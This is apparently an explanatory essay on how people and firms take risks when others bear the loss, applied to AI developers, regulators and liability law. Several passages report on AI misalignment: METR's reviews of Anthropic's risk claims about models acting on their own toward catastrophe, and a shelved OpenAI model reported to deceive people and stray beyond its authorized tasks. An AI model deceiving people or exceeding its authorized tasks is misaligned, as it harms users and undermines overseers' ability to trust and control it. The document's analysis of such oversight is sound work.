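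Only δ reduces the weight given to a person's welfare because of when they live. In his 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. William Nordhaus, an American economist, used 1.5% in a 2007 model, partly to match the returns people demand when they save and invest. Welfare 100 years from now gets about 90% of the weight of present welfare at Stern's rate and 23% at Nordhaus's.

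The 7% rate was based on the average return on private investment. Its defenders argue that if a dollar can earn 7% elsewhere, investing it would leave future people better off than spending it on a climate project that returns 3%. This is a good argument if someone actually invests the money and passes the proceeds to the people harmed. If the present generation spends the money on itself, the people harmed get neither the climate protection nor the proceeds.

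### Free-riding, doubt and loyalty

A country can also spend little on climate protection while caring about foreigners. A ton of emissions might do $5 of damage to each of ten equal countries and cost $20 to avoid. A country that cares only about itself won't pay $20 to save itself $5, although the world would avoid $50 in damage.

Now let the country count each dollar of foreign damage as w dollars of its own. It will avoid the ton when

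5 + 45w > 20

which means when w is above one-third. A country that refuses may still count foreigners at 30 cents on the dollar. If it also thinks there is only a 50% chance that the damage will happen, it will refuse unless w is above about 78 cents. Low spending puts a ceiling on a country's concern for strangers, and doubt about the science raises that ceiling.

Conversely, using a worldwide figure does not prove concern for foreigners. If all ten countries agree to avoid one ton each, every country pays $20 and saves $50, so even a completely selfish country should sign. American officials have defended the worldwide figure partly on these grounds, hoping that other countries would count damage to Americans in return.

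Doubt may be sincere, as it was for players who didn't know the threshold and held back even with their own money at stake. It may also be convenient, since people in the dot experiment became more optimistic when a stranger would share the loss. The EPA justified its 2026 repeal by saying that the emissions are not a dangerous contribution, not that foreigners don't matter. *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet*, by three critics of the repeal at an environmental group (Hankins, Doniger and Levin, 2026), argues that it will also raise Americans' power bills. If that is right, indifference to foreigners can't fully explain the repeal, because a government that cared only about Americans would have had a reason to keep the limits.

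Loyalty to compatriots is harder to dismiss as a mistake. A government answers to its own citizens and spends their taxes, and most people think it may put them first. But a domestic-only figure goes further and gives foreigners no weight at all. The case for putting citizens first is also weaker when a country is causing the harm than when its government is deciding whom to help, and few people would accept loyalty to compatriots as a reason for a factory to dump waste across a border.

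### Separating the explanations

An experiment could separate these motives by offering people the same protection at the same price and changing only who would be harmed: the players themselves, living compatriots, living foreigners, or people of either group a century from now. The researchers would tell players the odds so that doubt about the danger couldn't affect their choices. Some players would decide alone, and others would commit to pay only if everyone else did.

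If people pay for foreigners once everyone has to pay, free-riding explains why they held back before. The share of players who wanted more than 10 units fell from 32% to 12% under Hauser and colleagues' vote, which suggests that free-riding explains part of the problem. If people pay something for foreigners but less than for compatriots, and pay more when their own side caused the danger, loyalty is the better explanation. If people are indifferent to foreigners, they will pay almost nothing for them even when the danger is certain, the price is low and everyone else has to pay.

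The researchers could test for convenient doubt by leaving the odds unclear and paying people for accurate estimates. Those estimates should be the same whoever would be harmed if people's doubt depends only on the evidence. If people rate the same danger as less likely when it threatens foreigners, their doubt comes at least partly from caring less about them.

Researchers can use government records for a similar check on discounting. Nuclear waste can endanger a country's own citizens for thousands of years. If officials use a high discount rate for climate damage and a much lower one for waste buried at home, distance in time can't explain the difference. They would need some other reason for giving climate victims less weight.

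## How far the evidence applies to AI developers and regulators

People who build advanced AI can't count on others to suffer the damage instead of them, because the worst accident they worry about would kill them too. In this they differ from a rich country, which can expect other countries to suffer much of the damage from its emissions. In other ways, AI developers resemble the people in the earlier experiments. *Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models, keep much of the gain if a model succeeds, as the money managers did when they took a share of the profits. They also have rivals, like the paired players in the AI race experiment, and estimate the danger themselves from unclear evidence, as investors did with the red and blue dots.

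The experiments also differ greatly from AI development. Most involved students who could lose a few euros in an afternoon, whereas a frontier developer is an organisation with billions of dollars at stake, watched by safety staff, investors and the public. No study appears to have asked developers to make the same risky choice for themselves and for other people, so nobody knows whether, or by how much, their choices would differ. The best available evidence is indirect: what developers stand to gain and lose, what their leaders say about the odds, and what the companies do.

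### Sharing the danger but not the gain

A founder who would die in an AI catastrophe seems to have a strong reason to be careful, but the strength of that reason depends on what the founder gets if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

Let 1 be the value a person places on the rest of their life, and let b be what successful AI would add to it. The person ends up with 1 + b if all goes well and with nothing if everyone dies. Going ahead is better for them on average when

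(1−p)(1+b) > 1, or equivalently p < b/(1+b)

Suppose AI would add 2% to the value of an average person's life and 20% to the value of an AI company founder's life, because the founder also gets a fortune, fame and a place in history.

| | Gain, as a share of the value of life | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | Average result at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 2% | 2.0% | −8.2% |
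| Founder | 20% | 16.7% | +8.0% |

The founder and an ordinary person would die in the same catastrophe, and they believe the same odds. At a 10% risk, the founder is still better off in expectation, while almost everyone else is worse off. The founder would lose as much as anyone else but accepts more risk because the gain is larger, whereas the decider in the earlier arithmetic took too much risk because they bore only a small part of the loss.

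Sharing the danger also gives a selfish founder too little reason to pay for safety. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. By the same standard, a safety measure that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $10 to each American, or about $3.4 billion to all 340 million of them. A founder who valued their own life at $1 billion would gain only $1,000 from it.

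### How much risk could faster growth justify?

The 2% and 20% in this example are assumptions. Economists have tried to work out what the figures should be by comparing the benefits of faster growth with the chance of losing everything.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a planner who counts everyone equally and must decide whether to use an AI. The AI would raise growth in consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, but it also carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The highest chance the planner should accept depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. This is η in the formula for the discount rate, and economists also use it to measure *risk aversion*.

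If risk aversion is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, with no upper limit. If it is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, and people in rich countries are already near it. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the well-being that unlimited consumption could bring. The table gives the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept.

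| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, with death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer much more than greater wealth does, because each extra year of life doesn't lose value the way each extra dollar does. In the last column, AI raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

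A simpler version of the model shows how much the planner's decision depends on the odds. The planner can stop using the AI at any time, and each year of use adds 10% to consumption but carries a 1% chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts at either level of risk aversion. Jones values a year of life at about six years of consumption, so a 2% risk is equivalent to losing about 12% of a year's consumption, which is more than the 10% gain.

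Jones points out, however, that rich people should be less willing to gamble, because they have more to lose and need the money less. With a risk aversion of 2, and leaving out ordinary growth, an average American would accept up to a 14% chance of death for unlimited consumption. Someone who consumes ten times as much would accept only about 1.4%. The model therefore doesn't support a founder's limit of 17% unless the founder wants something other than consumption, such as power or achievement, or is unusually willing to gamble.

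In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a planner who must decide how much risk of immediate extinction to accept for AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. When they discount the future at 3% a year, a planner with a risk aversion of 1 accepts up to a 45% chance of extinction. At 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (Their text prints this as 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.0028 as a probability.) They expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the real decision, and think these people's lives suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk." If so, a handful of people could accept a gamble that most others would refuse. But Growiec and Prettner base this on the leaders' careers and public appearances, and didn't measure anyone's attitude to risk.

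Their limit of 0.28% also rests on a doubtful assumption, because their results fit their formula only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. A year of life would then be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If people consumed 50 times the minimum, the acceptable risk under the same formula would be about 9%. In both models, the acceptable risk falls steeply as risk aversion rises, but the models don't establish whether the right limit is 0.3%, 2% or 9%.

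### Catastrophes that developers would survive

An AI disaster could kill many people without killing everyone. If an attack planned with the help of AI killed a million people at random, a founder would have about a 1-in-8,000 chance of being among them. A 10% chance of such an attack means 100,000 expected deaths, but it adds only a 1-in-80,000 risk to the founder's own life. The founder's position is much closer to that of the fertilizer company in West, Texas, than to that of someone facing extinction.

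In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to judge who would suffer from 24 kinds of AI risk and who should prevent them. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts completed three rounds between September and November 2025.

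The experts rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the risks. They usually rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable, mainly because developers could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. The experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for preventing harm. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, since those best able to reduce the risks aren't the most exposed to them.

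The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments did nothing more than they were already doing. With practical, affordable safety measures, that number fell to five. The estimate for competition between developers had one of the largest drops, from about 17% to 7%, which suggests that the experts don't think a reckless race is inevitable.

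These probabilities should be treated with caution. The study counted either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a "catastrophe". At $10 million a life, that loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so some of the catastrophes the experts had in mind may have been a hundredth the size of others. Most participants specialised in AI risk, some volunteered, and they rated only the risks they knew best. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe. The ratings of who is exposed are more convincing than the probabilities. They show that developers have an incentive to take too much risk, but not that developers act on it.

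### What leaders say about the odds

Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) and Elon Musk (xAI), have mentioned in interviews a chance of about 10–25% that AI leads to disaster. They also report that these companies have meanwhile kept building more powerful models.

The figures come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development. They are brief answers to questions about different outcomes and periods, so they are much rougher than a risk estimate for an aircraft or a reactor. Still, a leader who believed them and cared only about themselves would need a large reward to go ahead. By the formula above, the gain would have to be worth 11% of the value of their own life at a 10% risk, and a third of it at a 25% risk.

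Whether going ahead would be reckless, judged by the total result, depends partly on how much AI improves medicine. If AI only makes people richer, a 10–25% risk is well above the limits of 1.9% and 4.9% in Jones's model. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the limits rise to between 26% and 29%, and the model treats the same gamble as acceptable. A leader who expects AI to cure most diseases could therefore give a high estimate of the risk and build it anyway without being indifferent to other people.

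Rivalry gives leaders another reason to accept the risk. Suppose a leader believes that a rival's AI would have a 25% chance of killing everyone and their own company's a 20% chance. If their company builds it first, the expected number of deaths falls by 400 million, so someone who cared equally about all eight billion people would want to win that race. But every company's leader can believe that their own AI would be safer than their rivals', and they can't all be right. Joining the race also adds a competitor, which may make everyone hurry.

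Leaders' estimates of the danger are high, whereas leaders who were fooling themselves as investors did in the dot experiment should play it down. Growiec and Prettner list a far lower estimate, 0.38%, from "superforecasters," people with strong records of prediction. Leaders may have other reasons to give high numbers, such as making their technology sound powerful. If they do deceive themselves, it may be less about whether AI is dangerous than about whether their own company will handle it better than others would.

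Surveys of people who work on AI offer a little support for motivated belief. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks. The average answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), was 3.57 among people working in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. At most about 18 respondents worked in industry and 10 in safety research, and only a tenth of the people Field contacted took part. People who worry about catastrophe may also choose to work on safety, so their jobs may not have caused their views. The industry group was also the least likely to agree that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, although it would have the most to gain from believing that.

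O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in 2024, most of them at universities. Of these, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier survey. Yet both groups chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as the three leading harms. The researchers differed from the public mostly in expecting larger benefits. They may have convinced themselves that their work is valuable, but they also know more about what the technology can do. Only 3% of the researchers named a threat to humanity's existence as their greatest worry, so the leaders' figures don't represent the field.

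### Would the public rather wait?

Another of the earlier yardsticks is the risk that the people exposed to it would accept. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 933 Australians on this question. It found that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would refuse even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

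The aviation result is the weakest of these. Survey respondents lose nothing by saying they want AI to be as safe as flying. Noetel then compares forecasters' estimates of a 2–12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 with a 1-in-30-million chance of dying on a flight, and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier. He compares this risk to five airliners crashing every day.

Airline deaths happen every year and are recorded. The AI forecasts describe one possible disaster that probably won't happen, and Noetel's comparison spreads its expected deaths over many years. The result depends heavily on how the calculation is done. Someone who flies once a year for 75 years has about a 1-in-400,000 chance of dying in a crash. For them, a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten is 800 times as dangerous, and a 2% chance of extinction is 8,000 times as dangerous. The ratios would be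 smaller for a frequent flyer. If the forecasts are roughly right, AI is still far more dangerous than flying, but "4,000 times" is more precise than the evidence supports.

The question about a ten-year delay is better because it includes a tradeoff. But respondents had to assume a 5% risk, which many may not believe. In a separate Roy Morgan poll of 1,413 Australians in October 2025, only 25% thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years. The 80% figure therefore shows what people would want if the risk were 5%, not how dangerous they think AI is.

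Delaying AI could also lead to deaths, if AI would cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI halved that number as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.4% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The ten-year delay in the Australian survey lowers the risk by 0.45 points a year, so it would save about 360 million lives and lose about 300 million.

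Several things would change that result. An AI that halved the death rate immediately would be extraordinarily useful, and if the benefits came more slowly, fewer people would die because of a delay. Extinction would also prevent all future lives and take decades from the young, whereas most people who die in an ordinary year are old. But a ten-year delay would achieve nothing if it didn't make AI safer. People who disagree about a pause often disagree about how much safer it would make AI.

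Jones's limits of 26–29% don't settle whether to use AI now or wait, because his planner chooses between using it now and never using it. People who wait still get the benefits later. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk can't be reduced any further.

The answers about a 1% risk show how much the standards can differ. Someone who expected to live another 40 years would gain 20 years from the gamble and lose about seven months on average to the risk. Judged by the total result for people now alive, a developer should take that gamble. But another standard is whether the people bearing the risk would accept it, and half of the Australians said no. They may have doubted the promised benefits, or they may think human extinction is much worse than their own death.

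### Checking one company's risk claims

Surveys and interviews don't show whether a developer's detailed risk estimates are too optimistic. A better test is to give outsiders the same evidence and compare their conclusions with the developer's, as critics did with Fouchier's bird flu research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did something similar three times in late 2026 with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

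*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible." Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rated a similar risk as low rather than very low. The change is some evidence that the company does not always believe what suits it.

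Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that claim for METR in October. (*Misalignment* means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend.) Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because its safeguards would stop one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They had seen only the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

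In November METR published two more reviews, after Anthropic had given it much more access. Both concerned the danger that AI could speed up AI research so much that people can't make AI safe in time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, although it based this on what it expected from future models.

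METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves the public unable to check the conclusion.

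METR was less confident than Anthropic each time, as motivated belief predicts, but their disagreement was modest compared with that between Fouchier and his critics. It's also hard to measure, because people can use "low" for very different risks.

METR may not be fully independent either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Such ties would probably make the reviewers too kind to Anthropic, so their criticism is more convincing than their agreement. The reviews also cover only one company, which chose to allow outside review. Developers that refuse may be more careless or just more private.

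### When developers hold back

Developers appear to care about more than speed, since at least one has given up a release that was ready to sell. OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

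This is evidence of restraint, since OpenAI gave up sales while its rivals kept releasing models. But concern for strangers isn't the only possible explanation. Customers don't want a model that deceives them, and OpenAI would have shared the blame for whatever the model did. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay probably cost it little revenue. A stronger test would be whether a company withholds a model that customers want and that endangers only other people.

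Many people in the industry have also asked for a slower pace. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

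A leader gives up much less by publicly calling for a slowdown than by stopping work, and could make the call without meaning it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described Amodei's later plan for legislation as "regulatory capture," meaning that the rules would protect the companies asking for them. Amodei also opposes a general pause. But asking for a joint slowdown while continuing to build isn't necessarily hypocritical. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm would do this if it wished nobody had started the race but would be worse off dropping out alone.

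Some developers may be more willing to hold back if a rule binds everyone, as players in the intergenerational goods game were, although developers would give up far more money. Leaders who sincerely want a slowdown should be willing to accept rules that cost their own company more than they cost its rivals.

### Blame and rivalry among regulators

Officials who regulate AI don't get the rewards a founder does, so the evidence on drug regulators might seem to fit them better. People could blame officials more easily for an AI disaster than for deaths caused by delaying AI, which should make officials too cautious.

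But two differences weaken this prediction. Unlike the hidden victims of a blocked drug, a company that can't sell its model knows exactly what it has lost and can complain loudly. Officials also fear that another country will get ahead. An official who expects blame for both kinds of mistake will allow a release when

p × B < r × R

where p is the chance that the model causes a disaster and B is the blame for allowing it. On the other side, r is the chance that holding the model back lets a rival country take the lead, and R is the blame for that.

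Suppose B is 200 and R is 40. If a delay has a 25% chance of giving a rival the lead, the official accepts up to a 5% chance of disaster. If tension between the countries raises the 25% chance to 75%, the official accepts up to a 15% chance of disaster, even though the model is just as dangerous as before and the official cares just as much about the public.

American policy in June 2026 combined caution and rivalry. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for the government to see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order included a statement that it didn't require licenses. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI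 also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

The government took its own country's leading models off the market for 19 days, which suggests it cared about more than winning a race. Rivalry may also have been a motive, since governments use export controls to keep technology away from foreign rivals, and the episode doesn't show which motive mattered more. But it shows that a government with light written rules can still intervene abruptly when something worries it.

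European lawmakers, by contrast, voted in July 2026 to postpone the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay suggests that fear of blame doesn't always make officials cautious. Lawmakers may have worried that European companies would fall behind, or thought that companies and regulators weren't ready. These duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the postponement is weak evidence of how European officials would treat a risk of extinction.

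Officials also seem more relaxed about AI than their voters, at least in Australia. In Noetel's survey, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little, and 26% that it would regulate too much. But Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, has argued that AI-specific rules should be a last resort. Carpenter's account of the FDA's audiences suggests a reason, since companies follow AI policy much more closely than most voters do. A serious accident could change that quickly, as thalidomide did for drugs.

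The table sets out how well the main findings from other fields apply to AI.

| Finding | Does it apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People gamble more when they keep the gain and others bear much of the loss | Probably, for disasters that developers would survive | The incentive is the same, but nobody has tested it with such large stakes |
| People who would share the loss take less risk | Only partly | Founders would die in an extinction, but they may gain much more than others if AI succeeds |
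| People choosing for others are more careful in medical decisions | Not to developers | The physicians had nothing to gain, and developers do |
| People become optimistic when a stranger could be hurt and the odds are unclear | Possibly | METR was less confident than Anthropic, but some leaders state high risks openly |
| People copy a rival's unsafe moves | Partly | Developers do compete, but the players risked only their own earnings, and some leaders want a joint slowdown |
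| A safety argument may be less certain than its conclusion | Yes | METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
| Frequent small failures correct bad estimates, as in aviation | Only for everyday faults | Nobody can learn from a series of extinctions |
| Fear of blame makes officials too cautious | Partly | Officials may also expect blame if another country takes the lead |
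| People hold back when a rule binds everyone | Possibly | The players gave up very little, while developers could give up billions |
| The size of the effects in the laboratory | No | The experiments used small sums and mostly even odds |

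## Whether making risk-takers pay reduces the risk

If a company takes too much risk because other people bear most of the loss, an obvious remedy is to make it pay for that loss. Courts do this by awarding damages to the people it harms. A company that keeps the whole gain and pays for the whole loss can make the right decision even if it considers only its own interests.

But nobody can pay more than they have. A company is *judgment-proof* if it could cause more harm than it could pay for. The economist Steven Shavell worked out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company counts possible harm only up to the value of its assets, because victims or taxpayers will bear the rest.

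### Harm a hundred times larger than the firm

Suppose a chemical firm has assets of $10 million and could cause an accident that does $1 billion of harm. A safety system costing $500,000 would cut the chance of the accident from 2% to 1%.

| | Loss in an accident | Average loss without the system | Average loss with the system | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $1 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
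| The firm | $10 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The system prevents harm worth twenty times its price, but the firm would lose $400,000 on average by buying it. The threat of damages would make the system worth buying only if the firm had at least $50 million in assets. The fertilizer company in West, Texas, was in a similar position, with insurance that covered about 0.4% of the losses.

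The example assumes *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would count the safety system as reasonable care, buying it would free the firm from all liability and save it $200,000 instead of $100,000. A negligence rule can therefore lead a firm to take care when it is somewhat too poor to do so under strict liability, but the firm in the example would still refuse to buy the system.

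Lawmakers could require the firm to insure itself for the full $1 billion. An insurer that can check for the safety system would charge about $20 million without it and $10 million with it, so the firm would want the system. The firm might be unable to afford either premium and have to close, which is the right result unless the business is worth more than its expected harm. But if the insurer can't check, the premium will be the same either way. The firm then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer will also pay the $10 million in damages that the firm would have paid itself.

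### Bankers who married at the right time

Banks are a good place to test the theory because lawmakers have changed how much bankers lose when a bank fails. For much of the 19th and early 20th centuries, most American bank shareholders had *double liability*. If a bank failed, a shareholder whose shares had a face value of $100 lost the shares and could owe the bank's depositors up to another $100.

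*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) studies bankers who differed in how much of their family's wealth was at risk. Under common law, a New England husband took ownership of his wife's movable property, and his creditors could seize it. Starting in the 1840s, the New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only in new marriages. Two bank presidents of the same age in the same county could therefore stand to lose very different amounts, depending on when they had married.

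The researchers traced the marriages of several hundred national bank presidents between 1867 and 1873. At banks whose presidents had married under the new laws, the ratio of loans and securities to capital was 9.6 percentage points higher. The average ratio in 1873 was 134%. These presidents were also slower to write off bad loans and made more loans that broke the rules. During the depression that followed the Panic of 1873, their banks lost an extra 5% or so of their capital.

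Elijah Drew was president of the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston. His second wife, whom he married after the law changed, inherited $250,000 in 1873. Drew made large loans backed by speculative land in Texas and ignored a bank examiner who told him not to pay dividends. When the bank collapsed in 1877, the regulator claimed $140,000 from him and recovered nothing. Mrs. Drew had promised to help, but changed her mind when she learned how large the losses were.

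Many of the protected presidents were widowers who had remarried, so they might have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the law. The results held when Koudijs and colleagues controlled for age and age at first marriage. The effects on debt and losses were also largest among presidents whose wives came from richer families, as we would expect if the protected property was the cause. When they looked only at banks that changed presidents, the effect on debt was smaller and less certain.

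More risk isn't necessarily bad, since cautious bankers may refuse to lend to promising businesses. The researchers therefore checked whether local firms were more likely to adopt steam power, then an expensive new technology, where protected presidents controlled more of the banking capital. They found no difference.

### Four thousand banks in the Great Depression

By 1928 a few states had dropped double liability for the banks they regulated or had never adopted it. Shareholders in those banks had ordinary *single liability*, so they could lose only their investment. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared banks in six of these states with banks of similar size in neighboring states that had double liability, about 4,200 banks in all. They matched areas that shared a regional Federal Reserve Bank and where nationally regulated banks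 had failed at similar rates.

Between 1929 and February 1933, roughly 37% of banks with single liability closed, sold themselves to another bank or had to raise emergency capital, compared with roughly 29% of banks in the double-liability states. The difference was 8.4 percentage points, and single-liability banks had the higher rate in all eight pairs of areas. Using national banks to adjust for local conditions made the estimated effect larger but less certain.

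Shareholders paid the extra money only after a bank had failed, so the money couldn't have prevented the failure. Aldunate and colleagues conclude that the threat of paying made shareholders and managers more careful.

Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*. They compared the gap between national and state banks in New York, where all banks had double liability, with the gap in New Jersey, where only national banks did. From 1925 to mid-1929, they found no significant difference in how much cash or capital the banks held. If anything, banks with double liability held slightly less of both.

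Double liability may have two opposite effects. Shareholders have more to lose, which should make them more careful. But depositors have less to lose, so they have less reason to watch the bank and move their money if it looks unsafe. During the Depression, deposits fell by about 2.75 percentage points more every six months at single-liability banks than at double-liability ones.

These results conflict less than they seem. Aldunate and colleagues also found no consistent difference in debt or cash in 1928. Both teams measured risks that depositors could see. A bank gains little by taking those risks, because depositors will ask for higher interest or leave. The quality of a bank's loans was much harder to see. If single-liability banks made worse loans, the difference might not have appeared until borrowers stopped paying. Aldunate and colleagues' pairs include New Jersey and New York, and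 there too they found more distress on the New Jersey side.

Anderson and colleagues think depositors withdrew money from single-liability banks because it was less protected there, while Aldunate and colleagues think those banks were financially weaker. If Anderson and colleagues are right, some double-liability banks survived because their depositors left their money in, not because their shareholders had been careful, and the 29% figure overstates the effect on risk-taking.

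This objection is weaker against the marriage study. The new laws shielded only the president's household, and presidents owned about 20% of their banks' shares on average, so depositors kept most of their extra protection. The protected presidents had also taken on more debt before the crisis began. Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that bankers take less risk when they have more to lose, though their estimates of how much less differ.

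Shareholders didn't always pay what they owed under double liability. Koudijs and colleagues report that the regulator billed shareholders of failed national banks $6.8 million in the 1870s and eventually collected 41% of it. Congress and the states abandoned the system after 1933, partly because many shareholders who had to pay had played no part in running the banks.

### Pollution and abandoned wells

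Depositors choose their bank, and before deposit insurance they could punish a reckless one by leaving. People who live near a factory usually can't do this, so limiting the risk they face depends more on making the factory liable for harm.

Companies often own factories through subsidiaries, which limits what the parent company can lose. American courts used to disagree about when a parent had to pay to clean up a subsidiary's hazardous waste. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that owning and supervising a subsidiary was not enough to make the parent liable. The ruling gave new protection to parent companies in the parts of the country where courts had been stricter. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared plants there with plants elsewhere and found that the ruling led subsidiaries to release 5% to 9% more toxic pollution.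 The plants seem to have spent less on controlling their emissions, and their production did not rise.

Oil and gas producers in Texas could drill a well, take the profits and go bankrupt before paying to plug it or clean up a leak. From 2001 the state required every producer to post a bond, which the state could collect if the producer didn't do this work. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower found that about 5% of producers left the business immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4%, while the largest 20% didn't change theirs. Groundwater contamination and other environmental problems fell sharply.

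This is close to what Shavell's theory predicts. The largest producers already had substantial assets to lose, so the bond changed little for them. The small ones had been judgment-proof, meaning they had too few assets to pay for the damage they might cause, and some of them could make a profit only if someone else paid for it.

The two studies are convincing partly because the rules changed in opposite directions and pollution responded as expected both times. But they concern ordinary damage, which happens often enough for a company, a bond seller or a court to estimate its cost. A bond large enough to cover an abandoned well would not make a company more careful about the risk of destroying a city.

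### Liability rules in the laboratory

Field studies can rarely show how careful a company would be with no liability. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) tested this with 180 students in Germany, who earned their starting money by doing sums. Each student played the role of a firm with 40 tokens. Each round carried a 5% chance of an accident that would wipe out another student's money, and the firm could pay one token to cut the chance to 1%. The table shows how often students paid.

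| Rule | Victim could lose 30 tokens | Victim could lose 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 49% | 55% |
| Strict liability | 69% | 65% |
| Negligence | 70% | 72% |

About half of the decisions were careful even without liability, and liability raised that share by only 15 to 19 percentage points. A purely selfish and risk-neutral student would never have paid to be careful without liability and would always have paid with it. In the earlier experiments on limited liability, students also took less risk than a selfish person would.

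Liability may also replace some of that conscience instead of adding to it. In the second half of the experiment, students without liability paid more often when the victim had more to lose, while students with liability didn't. The result was barely statistically significant, so it needs to be replicated.

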